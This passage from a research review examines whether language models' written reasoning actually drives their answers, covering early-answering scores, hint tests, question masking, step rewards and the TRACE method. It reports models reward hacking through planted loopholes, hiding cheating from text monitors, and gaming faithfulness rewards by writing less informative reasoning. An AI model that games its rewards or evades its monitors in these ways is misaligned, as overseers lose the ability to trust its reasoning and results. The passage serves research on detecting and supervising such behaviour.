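| GPT-3.5-Turbo, LogiQA | 0.40 (47%) | 0.51 (43%) | 0.38 (38%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, TruthfulQA | 0.30 (64%) | 0.32 (63%) | 0.35 (83%) |
| Llama 3 8B, AQuA | 0.61 (43%) | 0.63 (43%) | 0.68 (43%) |
| Llama 3 8B, LogiQA | 0.41 (38%) | 0.44 (45%) | 0.65 (44%) |
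| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.23 (56%) | 0.31 (55%) | 0.23 (75%) |

Training on high-scoring reasoning worked best for GPT-3.5-Turbo on LogiQA, where it raised the score by 0.11. Training on all of the model's own reasoning, without selecting for the score, raised it by 0.09, to 0.49, so selection accounts for only 0.02 of the gain. Training on high-scoring reasoning had no effect on this model's score on AQuA.

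The largest gain in the table came from training Llama 3 8B on answers alone, which can't have taught it to reason more faithfully. The score likely rose because the trained model gave its final answer a low probability at every cut, which raises the score even when the reasoning doesn't affect the answer.

Examples in the prompt had smaller effects. The highest-scoring examples raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's LogiQA score from 0.40 to 0.47 and its accuracy from 47% to 54%. On TruthfulQA, they raised GPT-4's score by 0.05 but lowered its accuracy from 90% to 81%.

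To edit activations, Ley and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of Llama's attention heads (the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on) to predict whether a sample would score above the median. They then shifted the activations of the two, four or eight most predictive heads in the direction associated with high scores. This did not significantly improve score or accuracy over the unedited model, and the best settings varied by task. They concluded that none of the three approaches reliably improved faithfulness across models and tasks.

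### Rewarding reasoning that other models can finish

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained a model to write reasoning that other models could follow to the same conclusion. In the first stage of their method, REMUL, the model being trained (the speaker) answers a question, and the researchers keep the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its reasoning. Three other models (the listeners) continue from each of these parts to an answer. The speaker's reward is the number of the nine continuations that end in its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the second stage, the researchers fine-tune the speaker on correct answers, without training it on the reasoning text, to recover accuracy lost in the first.

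They trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model of similar size, on 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and tested them on four other datasets. They report early-answering scores only for Qwen3-14B, based on accuracy at each cut instead of agreement with the final answer.

| Question set | Score before | Score after stage one | Score after both stages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after stage one | Accuracy after both stages |
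|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 0.580 | 0.665 | 0.626 | 31.3% | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| ZebraLogicBench | 0.520 | 0.587 | 0.566 | 32.6% | 28.9% | 35.7% |
| MuSR | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.325 | 65.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| FOLIO | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 75.3% | 74.5% | 77.3% |

The gains after the first stage come partly from the scoring, because an accuracy-based area grows when a model gets less accurate. On ZebraLogicBench, accuracy fell by 3.7 points. If accuracy fell by the same amount at every cut, the drop would account for 0.037 of the 0.067 gain.

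The results after both stages are more convincing, since final accuracy rose or stayed the same. On FOLIO, the trained model did worse when stopped early, with average accuracy along the curve falling from 71.6% to 66.8%, and slightly better when allowed to finish, gaining two points (about four questions). Its answers may depend more on the reasoning, or it may have lost some of its ability to answer immediately. The published scores can't distinguish these explanations because they combine accuracy with no reasoning and accuracy at later cuts.

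Sivakumaran and colleagues didn't reward the model for a high early-answering score, which makes the improvement harder to dismiss. Their reward could even have lowered the score, by encouraging the speaker to state its answer in the first line to get the listeners to agree.

In companion tests, the area for planted mistakes rose by 0.030 on average. The trained model's reasoning was up to 8% shorter on three sets and 2.6% longer on MuSR, so padding doesn't explain the gains. But the model rechecked its work less often, with phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on" falling from 4.37 to 3.70 per answer on BBEH. A model that checks itself less will leave more planted mistakes uncorrected, which raises the area for that test without making the reasoning a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

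In the hint test, the researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt and, where the model's answer changed, searched its reasoning for phrases such as "You said" or "Hint". The share of changed answers that mentioned the hint rose on all four sets, but on BBEH the rise from 56.7% to 59.3% came from 35 answers instead of 34. Across all four sets, the number of answers that changed without any mention of the hint fell from 505 to 466 out of 3,831 questions, an improvement of about one percentage point. The model also became more likely to adopt the suggested answer, with the rate rising from 38.6% to 41.8%.

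### Hiding the question when the model answers

The most direct way to stop a model from skipping its reasoning is to block its view of the question when it answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combined this with fine-tuning on four kinds of example:

- ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers;
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model must then give;
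- questions with a misleading addition, such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is" followed by a wrong option, where the model must keep to the answer its reasoning supports;
- reasoning and answers with the question removed.

For the last three, the training signal comes only from the answer, so the model learns to follow given reasoning without learning to write false reasoning. After training, the researchers also apply an attention mask, which sets the model's attention to the words of the question to zero while it writes its answer. The model can still attend to the reasoning and the answer options. On true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question, because the model needs some of it to identify the claim it is judging.

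Wang and colleagues tested three models on 500 questions from each of four sets. Each cell shows the early-answering score before and after, with accuracy in brackets.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 0.029 → 0.281 (92.2% → 94.4%) | 0.021 → 0.286 (96.4% → 96.6%) | 0.101 → 0.309 (85.6% → 87.4%) |
| ARC Challenge | 0.087 → 0.292 (86.2% → 86.8%) | 0.047 → 0.272 (91.8% → 90.8%) | 0.180 → 0.344 (72.8% → 74.8%) |
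| StrategyQA | 0.324 → 0.679 (60.8% → 76.6%) | 0.273 → 0.543 (74.0% → 78.2%) | 0.380 → 0.496 (60.8% → 62.8%) |
| LogiQA | 0.299 → 0.410 (45.0% → 52.8%) | 0.303 → 0.458 (52.0% → 54.6%) | 0.572 → 0.529 (26.0% → 42.8%) |

The scores rose in 11 of the 12 cases, mostly without a loss of accuracy. The score fell only for the DeepSeek model on LogiQA, as the model became better at the task. Before training, it had the highest score of any model, 0.572, but its accuracy was about what random guessing among four options would give.

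Wang and colleagues also tested the training and the mask separately. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mask produced nearly all of the gain on the science questions.

| Question set | Neither | Training only | Mask only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.266 | 0.281 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.295 | 0.292 |
| StrategyQA | 0.324 | 0.222 | 0.588 | 0.679 |
| LogiQA | 0.299 | 0.251 | 0.383 | 0.410 |

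A model that can't see the question and hasn't written any reasoning yet has only the answer options to go on, so its early answers are bound to differ from its final ones. On StrategyQA, masking more of the question made the trained Llama model appear more faithful, raising its score from 0.222 with no mask to 0.739 with a full one, while accuracy barely changed (71.8% and 71.4%).

On ARC Easy, the model's early accuracy, averaged along the curve, fell from at least 89.3% before the intervention to at most 77.5% after it. The second bound follows from the score of 0.281 and the final accuracy of 94.4%, since two different answers can't both be right. Similar reasoning gives the first bound.

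Llama's StrategyQA score of 0.679 is also suspect, because with two options a model that guesses until the last step can reach at most 0.50. Replacing its reasoning with filler text changed 93% of its answers, although guessing would change only about half. One possible cause is that the model often gave neither "True" nor "False", and these replies counted as changed answers. Counting the invalid answers at each cut would show whether this happened.

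The mask makes the answer depend on the reasoning only in a limited sense. The model computes the activations for its reasoning while it can still see the question, so they may already contain the answer, and the mask leaves them in place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. When they instead deleted the question and had the trained model answer from the written text, its accuracy on ARC Easy was 93.8%, but its early-answering score was only 0.066. The model needed much less of the text than it did under the mask, so part of the 0.281 may come from the mask disrupting the model at early cuts.

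A companion test suggests that the untrained model already used its written reasoning. When the researchers replaced Llama's reasoning on ARC Easy with reasoning for a different answer, 96.2% of its answers changed, compared with 97.6% after the full intervention. The untrained model could answer without the text but followed it when it supported a different answer, which is the overdetermined case from the previous section. Some of these changes may be copying, if the replacement reasoning states its answer. The clearest improvement was in a test that changes the question and keeps the reasoning fixed, where the share of answers that changed fell from 35.8% to 0.2%, as expected when the model can no longer see the question.

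### When the score itself becomes the reward

An early-answering score can rise for reasons largely unrelated to how well the reasoning explains the answer. On the question about Huhulians and their televisions, the forced answers B, B, B, D, D gave an area of 0.625. The table shows three ways to get a higher area.

| Change in the model | Forced answers | Area before → after |
|---|---|---|
| It can choose D early but learns to give another answer until its last sentence | B, B, B, B, D | 0.625 → 0.875 |
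| It restates the question in four extra sentences before it calculates | B, B, B, B, B, B, B, D, D | 0.625 → 0.81 |
| It used to know the answer at once and loses that ability | B, B, B, D, D | 0 → 0.625 |

The first two changes add nothing to the calculation. The third is harder to judge, because the model now does need its written steps. Someone who reads the reasoning may think this is a fair trade, but the developer should report both the higher score and the lost ability to answer without those steps.

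Another way for a model to raise the score is to put less useful content in its reasoning, and there is direct evidence that models do this when the score is the reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes a reward for causal importance of reasoning (CIR), meant to make models' answers depend on their reasoning during reinforcement learning. *CRoS* (2026) compares this reward, and one based on early answering, with ordinary outcome rewards and with its own method, which scrambles the reasoning instead of shortening it.

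| Training reward | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Informative steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 1,890 | 52% |
| Early answering | 350 | 41% |
| CIR | 316 | 31% |
| *CRoS* | 1,762 | 54% |

The two rewards based on removing text produced reasoning less than a fifth as long as outcome rewards did, and that reasoning often failed to derive the final answer explicitly. *CRoS* explains that such a reward can't distinguish the effect of the reasoning from the effect of losing information. A model whose reasoning contains little useful information has to guess more, and a guess is likely to change wherever the text is cut. The model can therefore earn the reward by becoming less certain. *CRoS* promotes its own method, so another group should repeat the comparison, but the difference in length is too large to be a measurement artifact.

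Rewards based on planted mistakes have a similar weakness, according to *CRoS*, because a model can earn them by no longer correcting itself. Optimising one measure also needn't improve the others. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B directly to mention hints, and the share of changed answers that mentioned the hint rose from 56.7% to 71.2% on BBEH. However, the model's early-answering score fell from 0.580 to 0.503, and its accuracy fell by five points.

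### Evidence for a real improvement

No study here rules out all of these explanations. Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed only the prompts, so their model can't have lost any ability through training, and they tested both planted mistakes and misleading suggestions. Sivakumaran and colleagues ran both of those tests and also checked the length of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues swapped the reasoning and changed the question, but they didn't report the reasoning's length. Ley and colleagues relied on the early-answering score and accuracy. None of the three groups that trained models reported accuracy without reasoning before and after training, and nobody tested whether a model was withholding an answer it already had.

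A convincing study would publish that accuracy alongside the curves and the number of steps. On easy questions, where the score can't go very high, a large rise would mean the model had become worse at answering directly. The score has more room to improve on questions the model can't answer directly, provided its final accuracy doesn't fall.

Inserting mistakes into the reasoning should change more answers than rewording it does, and the model should still catch obvious errors. Having the model write new endings from an early cut can help detect whether it is withholding an answer. If nearly all the endings reach an answer that the model doesn't give when forced to answer at the cut, it may be withholding that answer, although the reasoning so far may simply lead there.

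Adding hints to questions is the best way to check what the reasoning leaves out. Researchers should report the share of all questions on which a hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. The share of changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint can rise simply because the model has learned to repeat what users tell it. At least one of these measures should be kept out of training, and the improvement should appear on tasks the model wasn't trained on.

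## Using the result when supervising reasoning steps

No existing method reliably makes a model's answers depend more on its reasoning, so supervisors will often have to work with steps that had little effect on the answer. How much this matters depends on what the steps are for. Post-hoc steps are poor evidence for an auditor who wants to know how the model reached its answer. A developer who rewards steps during training may get better-written reasoning from a model that still reaches its answers the same way. But step scores can help choose the best of several finished solutions even if the steps had no effect on the answers.

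### Auditing how an answer was reached

Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model copied its answer from a leaked key instead of solving the problem. Suppose also that the model writes a sound-looking derivation 95% of the time when it solves the problem and 90% of the time when it copies. After reading such a derivation, the auditor should change the estimate to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.90}{0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 0.19.$$

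An auditor who reads a derivation learns almost nothing about whether the model calculated its answer or copied it, because a model that copies can write the derivation nearly as easily. A step that couldn't have changed the answer is weak evidence for the same reason. The derivation is better evidence if early answering and planted mistakes show that the answer depends on it, though a hint that the text never mentions could still have influenced the answer.

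If the model writes that it will use the number in the answer key, the auditor should take this admission seriously even if the answer was already fixed, because a model that had solved the problem would rarely write that. Post-hoc reasoning therefore makes reassuring steps much less informative but has less effect on incriminating ones.

### How far the text lags behind the answer

Steps that read like deliberation but come after the answer has settled are especially misleading. In the experiment from the section on tasks, Boppana and colleagues compared a monitor, a second model that reads only the text, with forced answers and with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations. The gap between how fast the probe and the monitor improved was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227.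 Forced answers gave the same pattern, so the forcing prompt probably didn't create the monitor's lag. Some of the lag may come from the monitor's caution, because it could decline to name an answer.

*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) measured the lag in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, by forcing an answer every 2,048 thinking tokens. The answer counted as settled from the earliest point after which every forced answer matched the final one. The tests used a hard set of 1,276 problems, mostly competition maths and graduate-level science, and a broader set of 2,275 problems in maths, science, logic, general knowledge and coding.

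| | Hard set | Broader set |
|---|---|---|
| Samples whose answer settled before the end | 88% | 83% |
| Thinking tokens that came after the answer settled | 54% | 64% |
| Accuracy lost by stopping once three forced answers in a row agreed | 9.2 points | 2.4 points |

These shares are probably underestimates, because samples with fewer than 3,072 thinking tokens had no forced answers and counted as settling at the end.

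The text showed much less of the thinking that came after the answer was fixed. Lorup searched the thinking for explicit statements such as "the answer is" and looked for the point after which every such statement gave the final answer. Only 30% to 61% of samples contained such a point before the end, and only 5% to 11% of the thinking tokens came after it. Someone who waits for the model to state its answer would therefore think it was still deciding during most of the thinking that no longer changed the answer.

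Wrong answers also settled early, with 59% of the thinking still to come on both sets. Several rounds of checking that end in the same answer are therefore poor evidence that the answer is right. But a supervisor can't simply ignore the steps after the answer seems to have settled, because the model later revised many answers that had been stable for a while (last row of the table), as Liu and Wang's model did on MATH-500.

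Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared step by step when a model settled on the correct answer and when its written reasoning reached it, for nine models on seven question sets. They counted a model as settled when its activations, converted into probabilities for the next token, gave the correct answer a probability above 30%. They counted the text as having reached the answer when the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. On average, both or neither had happened at 61.9% of steps.

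This figure has two weaknesses. Both measures track the correct answer instead of the model's own, so a sample that ends in a wrong answer can score perfect agreement because neither event happens. Text that mentions the correct option only to reject it also counts as having reached the answer. Li and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers separately, which should help with the first problem but not the second.

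They also found almost no correlation (0.05) between this agreement and how often a model settled early. That makes sense, since a model has no lag if it settles on its answer and states it at the same point, whether in the first sentence or at the end. A low early-answering score is a sign to a supervisor that the later steps may not matter, but it doesn't show whether a reader could have noticed. With only 56 data points, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a modest relationship is still possible.

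### Catching reward hacking with forced answers

The lag between answer and text can itself be useful to an auditor. Reward hacking is when a model earns its training reward through a loophole, without doing the intended task. Some models do this openly in their reasoning, but others write a normal-looking solution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, reasoned that a loophole usually takes less work than the task, so a hacking model should be able to earn the reward early in its reasoning. They cut the reasoning at various percentages, forced answers, and calculated the average reward $\hat{R}(x)$ that the training checker would give when the model had a share $x$ of its reasoning. Their score, called TRACE, is the area under this curve:

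$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \hat{R}(x)\,dx.$$

A high score means the model could earn the reward early, so the scale runs opposite to the area over the curve. The researchers flagged a sample as hacking if its score exceeded the same model's average before reinforcement learning.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5 models in environments with deliberate loopholes. In one maths environment, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and the models learned to solve the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the result. This second loophole shows why the score uses the reward instead of agreement with the final answer. If the forced answers were −3, −40 and −12, the same-answer rate would be calculated as if these were three different answers, but the checker would reward all of them.

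The researchers identified real hacks by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one, or by running a checker without the loophole. They then compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged samples that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged (1 is perfect). For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers in maths, TRACE reached nearly 1.0, while the 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In coding, TRACE stayed at about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. When only part of the maths training data had a loophole, TRACE rose above 0.8, still ahead of the monitor. Across all their settings, they report that TRACE improved on their strongest monitor by more than 65% in maths and more than 30% in coding.

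Sorting the samples into two groups by score also helped find the loophole. When the researchers showed both groups to a language model, it correctly identified the problem ID as the source of the answers. Grouping the samples by the text monitor's labels didn't reveal the loophole.

The method has several limits, most of which Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge:

- The starting model has to be clean. If it already exploits hints, the threshold is too high and the test misses hacks.
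- A model that learns to keep writing after solving a problem will score higher even if it never cheats.
- The researchers planted the loopholes themselves, and real ones are likely to be subtler.
- Developers shouldn't train a model to lower its score. The researchers expect that it would learn to show the hack only at the end of its reasoning, though they didn't test this. The rewards based on cutting reasoning in the previous section went wrong in a similar way.

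TRACE also needs questions that an honest model can't answer early. On a set like ARC Easy, where a model gets 96% right with or without reasoning, an ordinary sample already scores about 0.96. A hacking model could score at most 0.04 higher, which is too little to detect.

### Rewarding steps during training

Researchers first studied whether rewarding reasoning steps improves them. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions to grade-school maths problems. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct. They also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts at each step whether the final answer will be right. Their best system reduced the share of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with a right final answer, the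 share with at least one faulty step fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

That system was trained without the step labels, first to imitate human solutions and then against the outcome reward model. The version that used the process reward model did about as well (12.9% and 3.8%). Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). They suspected that recognising correct steps was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They also warned that this may depend on how hard the answer is to compute with and without written reasoning. If so, the effect could disappear on tasks with low early-answering scores, because a reward model that can compute the answer directly does not need the steps.

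All of these error rates come from raters judging whether each written step was correct. Nobody tested whether the steps affected the answer. A model might choose 7.2% on the television question before it writes anything, then defend the choice with a garbled calculation. Rewarding correct steps will teach it to write 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, but it was already choosing the right option, so the reward doesn't push it to start getting its answer from the calculation. Rewarding the final answer as well, as Uesato and colleagues did, doesn't change this, because a right answer and a correct derivation are each rewarded whether or not the derivation led to the answer.

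Step rewards can also reward steps that come after the answer has settled. Li and colleagues warn that process reward models may reward fluent writing after that point instead of the computation that determined the answer. The seriousness of the problem depends on how the step scores are combined. Suppose a model writes 20 steps, each with a score of 0.9, and its answer settles after the ninth. If the scores are summed, the 11 later steps contribute 9.9 of the total reward of 18, but if they are averaged, the reward is 0.9 with or without those steps.

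| How the scores are combined | First 9 steps only | All 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 8.1 | 18 |
| Multiply them | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Take the lowest | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the scores are added, the last 11 steps account for more than half of the reward but don't affect the answer. Multiplying the scores discourages extra steps, including useful checks. Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem by treating each step separately. Their process-trained model generated 96 candidates for each step and learned from the one with the highest score, so a longer solution got no extra reward.

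Another way to reduce post-hoc text is to select whole solutions for training. Lorup fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B mostly on the model's own shortest correct samples. This cut thinking after the answer had settled by 51%, but thinking before that point by only 12%. On problems outside the training data, the fine-tuned model used about two-thirds as many tokens as the original, with nearly the same accuracy. But with a limit of 80,000 thinking tokens per sample, it solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems. Some of the thinking that looked unnecessary had therefore been useful on the longest problems.

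*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a reward model that scores steps is as opaque and as easy to game as one that scores outcomes. The paper promotes its own alternative, in which a program checks each step. A program that verifies the multiplication is much harder to fool than a model that rates it, but it can't show that the answer came from the multiplication.

### Labelling steps by finishing the solution

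Human step labels are expensive, and a common replacement closely resembles early answering. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. They kept a solution up to a given step, had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight endings, and compared the final answers with the correct one. The hard label is 1 if any ending is correct and 0 otherwise, and the soft label is the share of correct endings.

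The next table applies this to the television question. It uses the same forced answers as the rest of the report, and the numbers of correct endings are illustrative.

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Correct endings out of 8 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 6 | – | – |
| 1 | B | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | D | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | D | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A forced answer shows what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning at that point, while these labels show whether it can still reach the correct answer if it continues. After two sentences, the model has made no mistake but isn't ready to answer, so the forced answer is B and the label is good. The labels also depend on the correct answer, whereas early answering compares each forced answer with the model's own final answer.

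Neither label measures a step's contribution, which is the share of correct endings after the step minus the share before it. The first two sentences each have a soft label of 0.75, but six of the eight endings were already correct before the model wrote anything. Only the third sentence raised the share. On an easy question, nearly every ending is correct wherever it starts, so nearly every step gets a good label, including irrelevant ones.

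Hard labels can also mark false steps as correct. If each ending has a probability $p$ of recovering from a mistake, the chance that at least one of the eight recovers is $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 83% when $p = 0.2$. Guessing alone would give $p = 0.2$ on a question with five options, so hard labels suit free-form problems better than multiple-choice questions. *Math-Shepherd* used free-form maths problems and accepted that the labels would be noisy.

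These labels of a step's promise are noisy, but training on them still improved the model's answers. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with a reward after each step, and to 81.8% with a reward only for the outcome. On the harder MATH problems, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with outcome rewards. These results don't show whether the answers came to depend more on the steps. Testing that would take an early-answering experiment before and after the training.

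### Picking the best of several solutions

The best evidence for step scores comes from using them to choose between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem with a model built on GPT-4, multiplied the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, and kept the solution with the highest product. The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. They also tested 234 questions from recent school exams and maths competitions, which the model couldn't have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, choosing by step scores gave a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. They didn't train the model that wrote the solutions on these scores, so the gain came entirely from better selection.

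The gain is smaller in some other tests. When *Math-Shepherd*'s reward model chose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 47.0% of its choices on MATH were correct, against 45.3% for an outcome reward model. On GSM8K, the figures were 93.3% and 92.6%.

Selection works even with post-hoc reasoning because a valid derivation guarantees its conclusion, however the model arrived at it. If a model's answer to the television question is fixed at 24% from the start, its written reasoning can reach that answer only by skipping the multiplication, misreading the question or making some other mistake. A good step checker can find the mistake without knowing when the answer was fixed.

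This guarantee is weaker outside maths. A model recommending a medical treatment could list five true facts in its favour and omit the one that rules it out. Every step would pass the check, but the recommendation would still be wrong. Anyone using step scores on such tasks should first test how well the scores predict right answers.

Forced answers can also help to decide whether to generate more solutions. In a test that Lorup registered in advance, the system accepted a solution if its final answer matched the last two forced answers, and otherwise generated more. It solved 1,979 of 2,310 problems using 67% as many tokens as a system that always compared two solutions first, which solved 1,984. An answer that settles before the end can therefore be a sign of reliability when only the right answer matters, even though an auditor would find it suspicious.

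### Whether low scores undermine step supervision

Critics of step supervision can argue that low scores make it worse than useless, because rewarding steps that don't affect the answer makes the reasoning more convincing but no more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this combination. Li and colleagues provide some support for the premise that steps can leave the answer unaffected. They found 168,302 mismatches between when the model settled on an answer and when it stated it, and 58% of these were steps during which the model's commitment barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost the same, and cutting the reasoning at one of them gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. The 7.8-point difference is less impressive than it sounds, because their measure of commitment tracks the correct answer, so a forced answer is likely to be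 right where the measure is already high.

Harder tasks may not solve the problem either. Across 35 combinations of model and question set, Li and colleagues found that the timing of the text tended to match the model's commitment to an answer less closely where written reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model got 98.3% right on ProsQA, a set of planning questions, but the text and the commitment agreed on only 33% of steps. However, ProsQA strongly influenced the correlation, and a rank correlation wasn't statistically significant.

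A defender of step supervision can reply that a correct check is valuable however the model reached its answer. Mathematicians check proofs without knowing how their colleagues thought of them. One of the hacking models in the TRACE experiments had to count the ways of arranging seven books on a shelf, with the correct answer, 48, hidden in the prompt. It wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, but the product is 96. A supervisor looking for a mention of the hint would have found nothing, but one who did the multiplication would have caught the model forcing its calculation to match the hidden answer.

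The defender can also point out that models often need written reasoning for difficult tasks, where people are least able to check the answer themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its forced answers. Models also seem to need written reasoning for some kinds of cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues made the leaked answer harder to use by replacing, for example, 12 with 3×3+3. When the model had to calculate to use the hint, it had to write the calculation down, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect it, but the monitor failed when the model only had to copy the answer.

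Second thoughts in the text are informative too. Boppana and colleagues counted reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses. They found 0.020 per step when the probe was confident throughout and 0.045 when it wasn't, so the model was not just adding hesitation for show. But these moments didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence, so they are better evidence about the whole response than about any single step.

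The defence is convincing for checking whether the reasoning is correct, but only partly convincing for finding out why the model chose its answer, because two of its assumptions are questionable. Datta and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam showed that answers to difficult questions don't always depend on the reasoning. And the decisions that most need oversight aren't always difficult. A model can choose to flatter a user or hide a mistake without writing any steps, just as it can copy a leaked number.

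This objection applies less to process supervision of actions. Uesato and colleagues point out that the distinction between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, and grade-school maths is a special case in which the only actions are reasoning steps. If an AI agent deletes a file, the file is gone whatever the model wrote beforehand, so blocking the deletion has a real effect. But it is often unclear whether an individual action was right until its consequences appear.

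### A worked decision for two tasks

Suppose a supervisor has two sets of questions, and the model behaves on one as Lanham and colleagues' model did on AQuA and on the other as it did on ARC Easy. Suppose also that a step checker flags 80% of the solutions with wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of those with right answers. These rates are illustrative, and real ones would probably differ between the tasks.

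| | Like AQuA | Like ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without → with reasoning | 28% → 43% | 96% → 96% |
| Area over the curve | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Wrong solutions per 1,000 | 570 | 40 |
| Solutions flagged | 499 | 128 |
| Flags that are right | 91% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the solutions not flagged | 77% | 99% |

On the algebra task, the supervisor should first check that the answer changes before the text states it, and that planted mistakes change the answer more often than rewriting alone does. Adding misleading hints to some questions would show how often something outside the text influences the answer. If the results are good, the supervisor can place considerable trust in step checks as a test of the reasoning and moderate trust in them as evidence of how the model reached its answer. The checks can be used to select solutions, since accuracy rises from 43% to 77% among those that pass,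 but a pass isn't proof that the answer is right. Rewarding steps in training is also reasonable here, as long as the supervisor does more than add up the step scores, and afterwards repeats the early-answering test and measures accuracy without reasoning again.

On the science task, the questions are so easy that the score can't exceed about 0.07, so measuring the curve more precisely isn't worth the effort. Sorting the questions is more useful. The supervisor can have the model answer each question without reasoning, which takes little computation, and compare that answer with the final one. The two will differ on fewer than one in ten questions, and the steps are worth reading closely only on those. On the rest, the steps may be true and useful to a student, but the supervisor shouldn't use them as evidence of why the model chose its answer.

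Step rewards add little on this task. The answers are easy to check, and three-quarters of the checker's flags would be false alarms, so outcome supervision takes fewer resources and is probably just as good. If the supervisor suspects that the model is using something it shouldn't, such as a leaked answer or a user's opinion, the best test is to change that part of the question and see whether the answer changes.
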